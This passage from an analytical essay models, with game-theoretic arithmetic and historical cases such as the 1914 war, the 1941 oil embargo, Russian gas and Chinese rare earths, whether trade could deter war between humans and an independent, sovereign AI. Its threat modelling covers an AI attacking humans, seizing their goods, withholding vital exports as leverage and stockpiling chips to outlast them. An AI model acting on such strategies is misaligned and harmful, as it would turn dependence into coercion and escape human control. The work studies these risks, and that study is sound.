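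In an experiment before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Moses Shayo also gave some voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to trade for several weeks. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. This suggests that trade can change people's minds as well as their incentives, but the participants were people who could already vote for peace. Nobody knows whether an AI's goals would shift in the same way.

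The usual objection to the idea that trade keeps peace is that Germany and Britain went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. They did so even though Norman Angell had recently argued in *The Great Illusion*, largely correctly, that even the winner of a modern war would lose economically.

Dale Copeland thinks leaders' expectations explain this. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that trade encourages peace when leaders expect it to continue. When they expect others to cut them off, dependence becomes a reason to fight while they still can. On his account, Germany needed imported food and raw materials, and its leaders feared that rival empires would close their markets. Other scholars put more weight on the preventive motive, Germany's fear of Russia's growing army. Both fears gave Germany a reason to go to war, so it is hard to tell from 1914 how much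 each one mattered.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu dispute that the First World War shows trade failing to prevent war. In a 2012 article, they point out that the western powers, which had close economic ties, had settled several earlier crises, and that the war began in the east, among states with weaker ties, before alliances pulled the others in. Their argument has some merit, although Germany was Russia's largest trading partner.

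Copeland's theory is the most worrying one for a remote AI. Both sides would have good reason to expect their trade to shrink, and that expectation could end the protection years before trade fell. The AI would be learning to make its own chips while humans built other AIs to replace its services, and each side would know what the other was doing.

### What distance does to trade

Economists predict trade between two places with the *gravity equation*, which resembles Newton's law:

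trade = k × (income of A × income of B) / distance^e

Here *k* is a constant and *e* measures how quickly trade falls with distance. *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head, 2008) collected 1,467 estimates of *e* from 103 papers and found an average of about 0.9. At that value, doubling the distance cuts trade by 46 percent. An AI that moved from 500 km away to 10,000 km away would keep about 7 percent of its trade, unless its economy grew to about 15 times its old size.

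These estimates come from human countries, which trade less over long distances because shipping costs more and because people know less about distant markets and have fewer contacts there. An AI that spoke every language and could deal with a million customers at once might avoid much of this disadvantage.

How much distance would hinder a remote AI's trade also depends on what it sells. Avi Goldfarb and Bernardo Blum found in 2006 that Americans visited more websites from nearby countries, even though distance added no cost. But this held only for products that depend on taste, such as music and games. They found no statistical effect of distance for products such as software. An AI in Antarctica could therefore sell designs, code and medical advice almost as easily as one in Amsterdam, but distance would still hinder sales of physical goods, such as metal from the Moon.

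Trade can still give humans and a distant AI a reason for peace, but distance limits what they can sell each other. The AI can send information cheaply and within seconds, while much of what it needs in return is heavy or delicate and has to come by ship.

### Selling without a shared court

The contracts Salib and Goldstein propose work because a neutral court can make either side pay. An AI that becomes a sovereign state leaves that court's jurisdiction. If the AI fails to deliver, a customer can sue at home, but the judge can't enforce the ruling in the AI's territory. If the customer fails to pay, the AI can sue too, but the court may not recognise it as a legal person.

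Debts are hard to collect from a state, even one that everyone recognises. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, an American fund pursued it through the courts for years. In 2012, the fund persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled with the fund in 2016, largely because American courts could block its payments to other creditors.

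Independence also removes a benefit of trade that Salib and Goldstein hoped for. Once an AI has money and contracts to lose, a government can punish small offences by fining it or banning it from one line of business. A sovereign AI could ignore the fine. Humans would then have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off trade, a much less proportionate penalty.

Reputation can partly replace a court in keeping trade honest. In a sale without a contract, a trader gets 5 by cheating and 3 by trading honestly. If nobody deals with a cheat again, the cheat gets only 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains 2 today and loses 2 in each round after that, so honesty is the better choice as long as the trader values all the later rounds together more than this one. That condition is far easier to meet than the earlier one for peace, which required a trader to discount each sale by no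 more than 0.06 percent. Losing the court might therefore not destroy ordinary commerce. The large gain from attacking is still the harder problem, and no court could have dealt with it anyway.

Merchants have relied on reputation before. Avner Greif, whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and often had to trust agents overseas. They shared news about one another and refused to hire any agent who had cheated a member of the group. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that close-knit neighbours can settle disputes without much help from the law. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such informal arrangements would work in an economy full of strangers. They might work better for an AI that sold to twenty governments than for one that sold to everybody.

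A remote AI could also alter its own goals between deliveries, so ten years of honest trade might be poor evidence of what it would do next. And it would value a good reputation only if it expected to need customers. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an AI which robbed humans might keep its good name among other AIs. People, similarly, don't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds before making a deal, which humans couldn't do.

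Payment in advance protects the seller but puts the risk on the buyer. The two sides can reduce that risk by dividing a large deal into small ones. If a customer buys 1,000 units of computing in 100 instalments, neither side can steal more than 10 units' worth at a time. This wouldn't work for a vaccine formula, because a buyer can't tell whether the formula works without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. A bank in a neutral country could hold the money until laboratories had tested the vaccine, but the AI would then have to trust the bank and its government.

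Arbitration might help with larger disputes. The two sides could name private arbitrators in advance, and under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries generally have to enforce the arbitrators' decisions. A human company that won could seize any money the AI kept in those countries. An AI that won could have more trouble, because the convention allows a court to refuse enforcement if one of the parties lacked the legal capacity to make the agreement. The AI could avoid this problem by selling through an ordinary company in, for example, Singapore.

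Most of these substitutes require the AI to leave something valuable where humans can seize it, such as bank deposits or a subsidiary. This makes the AI's promises more believable, but its territory can't protect those assets. An AI that kept everything on its own island would be safer from seizure but would have little to offer as collateral.

### The example with trade

On the remote island in the earlier example, humans had a 0.4 chance of success, a combined prize of 60 and a cost of 20, so they gained 4 by attacking. Suppose they now buy things from the AI, and losing that trade would cost them 10:

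0.4 × (20 + 40) = 24, against 20 + 10 = 30

Attacking now leaves them worse off by 6. Any trade worth more than 4 would have been enough.

The same trade would also have protected the AI near the cities, where an attack brought in 36 and cost 30. With trade of 10, the cost rises to 40 and humans lose 4 by attacking. Moving to the island could then put the AI in danger. If its trade falls from 10 to 3, an attack there costs 23 and brings in 24, so humans gain 1 by attacking. In the gravity equation, with *e* at 0.9, trade falls by that much when the distance grows to a little under four times what it was.

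The example also illustrates Copeland's point about expectations. Suppose the trade is worth 1 a year to humans, and they value each year's trade 10 percent less than the previous year's. If they expect it to last forever, it is worth about 10 today. If they expect it to end after four years, it is worth about 3.4, and attacking leaves them slightly better off, even though the AI is selling as much as before.

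Trade can also increase the danger that humans fear, because an AI can spend its earnings on generators, chips and weapons. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and want to make an AI's rights conditional on the AI not doing so. They also argue that rights are more likely to prevent a war than to cause one. But in their model, an AI of moderate power is almost certain to fight if it has no rights, so granting them can hardly make war more likely. If war was already unlikely, the strength an AI gains from trade matters more. In the example, humans again gain by attacking once *F*, the future danger, rises from 40 to more than 55. Each unit of trade makes humans less willing to attack only if it adds less than 2.5 units of danger.

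Trade may protect the AI for longer than it protects humans. Suppose the AI has a 0.3 chance of defeating them, would gain 80 by doing so, and would lose 18 in the fighting and 10 in trade:

0.3 × 80 = 24, against 18 + 10 = 28

Attacking leaves the AI worse off by 4. If it later learns to make most of its own chips and the trade is worth only 2 to it, its losses from an attack fall to 20 and it gains 4 overall by attacking. Humans might still be buying its medicines and not want to fight.

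## Who can put pressure on whom when an AI supplies Earth

An AI that makes its own chips could stop trading with humans and hardly suffer, while humans who rely on its medicines might suffer a lot. This imbalance gives the AI *leverage*, the ability to make another party worse off, for example by withholding something that party needs. Leverage might protect the AI, because people have good reason not to bomb a supplier they can't do without. But it might also convince them that such a supplier is too dangerous to leave in place.

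### Dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade can give a country power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which he wrote with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind. Trade can bring in things the country needs for war, such as oil and metal, which he called the *supply effect*. It also lets the country put pressure on any partner that would suffer badly if the trade stopped, which he called the *influence effect*. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, but Bulgaria made up less than 2 percent of Germany's. Either government could threaten to end the trade, but Germany had little reason to take Bulgaria's threat seriously.

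The side that needs the trade less therefore has more power, and that side can be the buyer. An AI that bought most of a small country's copper could put pressure on it as effectively as one that sold it medicines, and might keep a host state loyal this way. Buying may even work better than withholding supplies. Pipes's *Political Power and the Arab Oil Weapon* reviews Roy Licklider's study of the 1973–74 oil embargo, which found that five consuming countries barely changed their policies on the Arab-Israeli dispute. The purchasing power of Arab states that had grown rich from higher oil prices did change the consuming countries' behaviour.

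A commentary on interest.co.nz cites countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own chips as current examples of the supply effect. In his 1978 article *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his earlier work on the influence effect for stopping at the imbalance and not asking how it might change. The dependent country usually thinks about the relationship much more than the dominant one does, so it may work harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep control. This may help humans less than it could have helped Bulgaria, because an AI can run as many copies as it likes to monitor its customers.

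### The first month and the third year

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. *Sensitivity* is the harm that a cut-off in supply does before anyone has changed their plans. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after the injured side has found other suppliers, substitutes or ways to use less.

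Suppose a remote AI sells nickel to Earth and buys chips, and then all trade between them stops. Humans lose 10 units a month at first, because their factories run short of metal. Over three years they reopen old mines, recycle more and redesign their batteries, and the loss falls steadily to 1 unit a month. The AI's computing is worth 100 units a month to it. It has no spare chips, and they fail at 9 percent a year, the rate in Meta's figures, so the share it has lost is

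after one month: 1 − 0.91^(1/12) ≈ 0.8 percent

after three years: 1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25 percent

| Monthly loss | After one month | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans without the AI's nickel | about 10 | 1 |
| AI without new chips | 0.8 | 25 |

Humans are more sensitive because they lose more at first, but the AI is more vulnerable because its monthly loss overtakes theirs after about ten months and its total loss does so after about twenty. If both sides can bear the same losses, the AI would win a dispute that had to end within weeks and lose one that went on for years. In practice, humans could bear more because their economy is far larger, although their losses might fall on a few industries with influential owners.

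Stockpiles change these results a lot. Humans with a year's supply of nickel would avoid most of the early harm. If the AI had three years of spare chips, humans would have almost no leverage over it until those ran out. Since neither side can easily check the other's warehouses, each might expect to outlast the other, in which case neither would give way.

The loss of chips would affect a growing AI much sooner. If it had planned to double its computing within a year, it would end the year with less than half of what it had planned.

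### When a supplier is hard to replace

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, reserves the term "chokepoint" for a near-monopoly that a country, or a group of close allies, can use to hurt others badly with little harm to itself, and most dependence doesn't meet that definition.

The United States is the world's largest importer, but it buys only about 13 percent of world imports, so countries that face its tariffs can sell elsewhere. Brazil and China both did so in 2025 and set records for total exports. Even a dominant supplier has little leverage if its product is easy to make. In January 2020, the United States was buying about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, which then curbed exports. Shelves emptied, but within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

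By this standard, nickel from a remote AI would probably not be a chokepoint, because humans also mine it in many places. A medicine that only the AI knew how to make would be a chokepoint until human chemists learned to copy it.

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory. If an AI can buy an input from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppose a shipment of chips is worth 30 to the AI and costs 5 to make. A single supplier could ask for anything up to 30, in money or in promises. Two rival suppliers would undercut each other until the price fell to about 5. Suppliers can avoid this by acting together, but each then has a reason to sell in secret.

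Leverage over an AI belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, so it can be misleading to say that "humans" have it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. The rest of the population, which also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, needs a caring AI much earlier. The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling chipmaking machines to a remote AI, but it wouldn't have to use that power to benefit people in Peru.

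The same reasoning applies to an AI that sells to humans. If five other AIs offered the same services, it would have no leverage over its customers, and they would lose little by attacking it. Humans who feared a remote AI would therefore have a reason to keep its competitors in business.

Leverage can also come from a position in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that networks of money, data and goods tend to develop hubs that nearly everyone has to go through. They think the resulting imbalances last, whereas Keohane and Nye expected such networks to have several hubs and become more balanced over time. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint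 effect*. Their term *weaponized interdependence* covers both.

When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it used its position in global finance to penalise foreign companies that did business with Iran, even ones with no American offices. Besides such a position, a state needs suitable laws and institutions to apply this kind of pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information, but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut countries off.

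An AI that ran a large share of the world's software would be a hub wherever its machines were. It could learn its customers' plans from their requests, and it would have no courts or legislature to limit how it used what it learned. A mining base on the Moon would be in a much weaker position, because it would need human banks to receive payment and human ports or launch sites for its imports.

A hostile state could also deter cargo ships from serving an AI on an island by hitting a few of them, without attacking the island. After the war with Iran began in 2026, Iran hit a small number of ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles. Fishman notes that other Gulf states' tankers then stayed away while Iran's own sailed through.

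### Oil, gas and rare earths

Japan in 1941 is a bad precedent for anyone who hopes to control an AI by cutting off its supplies. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, around four-fifths by common estimates. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and oil sales soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade. The Americans lost only a modest export business, while Japan lost nearly all its imported oil and had enough in storage for perhaps two years, or less in a major war.

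The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japan's leaders refused, but their country's oil reserves were shrinking every month. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. It captured them within months, but American submarines sank many of the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan. The war killed about 3 million Japanese and more than 100,000 Americans.

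The embargo wasn't the only cause, as Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. But it gave Japan a deadline and a target. An AI whose chips were failing would also have a deadline, and the factories in Taiwan would be an obvious target. They would be much harder to capture in working order than an oilfield, which makes trying to seize them less attractive. Humans who suddenly lost a vital import from an AI could be in Japan's position too.

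Russia had less success when it pressured Europe. In 2021 it supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it cut pipeline deliveries sharply, and that August European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and companies, and some energy-intensive factories closed.

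But the EU kept supporting Ukraine. It used less gas, filled its storage and imported liquefied gas by ship, much of it from the United States. Germany opened its first floating import terminal within ten months of the invasion. By 2023, Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15 percent, and in early 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports by late 2027. A mild winter helped, and a colder one could have made the adjustment harder.

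Russia was more vulnerable than its customers. The pipelines from its western Siberian fields led to Europe, so it couldn't simply send the gas to China. Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, reported a loss for 2023, its first in more than twenty years. A remote AI that built a cable, a port or a launcher for one group of customers would have the same difficulty switching to others.

China was much more successful with rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts to make strong magnets. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some car factories had to pause production. China announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year after President Trump met President Xi at the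 end of the month.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing interdependence* reports that the controls threatened to shut down the American car industry and complicate military production. The controls and China's refusal to buy American goods helped persuade the US government to roll back its tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions.

China risked very little by doing this. Fishman writes that it earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of its supply of neodymium, one of these metals, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Even if the true cost were a twentieth of that, it would be more than eight times what China earned from these exports.

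The controls also gave the United States a strong reason to find other suppliers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market", according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. In July, the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In early 2026, Vice President Vance brought together ministers from more than 50 countries to work on breaking China's monopoly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested this could take two years. Fishman calls that optimistic, because a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start producing. China may therefore keep its leverage for years, even as its customers pay to develop alternatives.

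A supplier can lose customers without threatening them if they fear depending on it. Four American companies hold more than 70 percent of the global cloud computing market, and European governments are already paying for alternatives in case the US government one day uses that position against them. People would probably worry at least as much about an AI with the same market share.

Humans would also have to decide whether to use their leverage to deter the AI or to weaken it. Fishman points out that deterring a rival and weakening it call for opposite policies. To deter an AI, humans would sell it plenty of chips, let it become dependent and threaten to stop selling if it attacked. To weaken it, they would stop selling now. Selling chips makes the AI stronger if the threat fails, but once humans stop selling, they can no longer threaten to stop. Fishman also advises against tightening restrictions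 gradually, because each step gives the target time to adapt.

### Goods worth stealing

An AI that produces things for Earth also creates something to steal. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models this problem with humans as the producers. The AI in the model cares nothing for humans, wants their zinc and is usually far too strong for them to punish.

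The AI may still hold back for the sake of its future income. Suppose it can take everything and get 10 this year but only 2 in each later year, because people who lose everything produce less. If it takes a moderate share, it gets 6 every year. Moderation costs it 4 this year and gains it 4 in every later year. With a *discount factor* of δ, meaning that it values next year's income at δ times this year's, it does better by holding back when

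δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6, so δ ≥ 0.5

In the harshest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of future income can't restrain it. Humans first choose how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus for sale, the AI steals it because stealing is cheaper than paying. If they produce only what they need themselves, there is so little to steal that the AI gains more by using its effort elsewhere.

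The AI can still get its zinc by paying in advance. Humans then produce what they owe and hand it over, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. By the time the surplus exists, the AI has already paid for it. If a purchase is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 3, it will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery cuts the value of the purchase by no more than half. A less patient AI ignores the humans, and they stay poor.

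Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Traders there could have robbed the villages that produced ivory, rubber and wax, so villagers kept few goods on hand, and the traders ended up giving them credit.

The argument applies only to things that don't exist yet. Land and power stations already exist, so an AI could take them without waiting for anyone to produce them. It might also force people to work. Thompson replies that a patient slave-owner would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that made them more productive, but this offers little reassurance.

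Thompson's paper considers only theft by the AI. Nobody has tested the reverse case, but the same reasoning suggests how a moderately powerful AI might protect itself from human thieves. An AI that stockpiles a year's worth of refined nickel on the dock gives humans something to take. On the remote island without trade, humans gained 4 by attacking. A stockpile worth 10 to them would raise *S*, the value seized, from 20 to 30 and their gain to 8.

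If the AI mined only to order, after its customers had paid, there would be no pile. A government that had paid for next year's nickel would also lose it by attacking. Without the pile, prepaid metal worth more than 4 would be enough to make the attack a mistake.

But payment in advance doesn't reduce *F*, the future danger that humans want to remove, and anyone could still seize the mine on the island. The AI would also want payment in chips, so humans would be making it stronger before it delivered anything. An AI planning a war would have good reason to take as many advance orders as it could.

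### Which exports protect the AI

A vital export protects an AI best when humans couldn't maintain the supply without the AI. If they could capture a nickel mine and run it themselves, they would keep most of the nickel, and the mine would give them a reason to attack instead of deterring them. Medical research that depends on the AI's own abilities protects it better, unless humans can capture the software too.

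The protection from trade also depends on who the customers are. A government that buys nothing from the AI has no trade to lose, so its *T* is zero. If the AI sold all its medicines to Japan and India, they would have a reason to defend it, but the United States would lose no trade with the AI by attacking it. An attacker might even welcome the harm to the AI's customers if they were the attacker's rivals. Selling a little to every military power could protect the AI better than selling a lot to two friendly ones.

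How much leverage a supplier keeps after a sale depends on the product. An AI that sells a vaccine formula can't take it back, so the buyer has no reason to fear a later cut-off. But if an AI ran a country's hospitals from day to day, it could cause deaths within hours by stopping. Attacking the AI would then do the country much more harm, but the country would also have a much stronger reason to want control of the AI.

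### The example with a vital export

On the remote island, trade worth 10 was enough to leave humans worse off by 6 if they attacked. Suppose the AI's export becomes vital and *T* rises to 20. If the future danger stayed at 40, they would now lose 16 by attacking. But they may fear that the AI will use a cut-off to force concessions, or spend its earnings on weapons. If *F* rises from 40 to 85,

0.4 × (20 + 85) = 42, against 20 + 20 = 40

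Attacking now leaves humans better off by 2, even though they have twice as much trade to lose as before.

The AI might become safer by giving up some of its leverage. Suppose it helps humans build a reserve of whatever it sells. They would lose less if the trade stopped, so *T* falls from 20 to 15. The AI could no longer do them sudden harm by stopping its sales, so *F* falls from 85 to 60:

0.4 × (20 + 60) = 32, against 20 + 15 = 35

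Attacking leaves humans worse off by 3. But too large a reserve can put the AI at risk. If humans stored enough to replace the trade completely, *T* would fall to zero, and they would gain by attacking whenever *F* was above 30.
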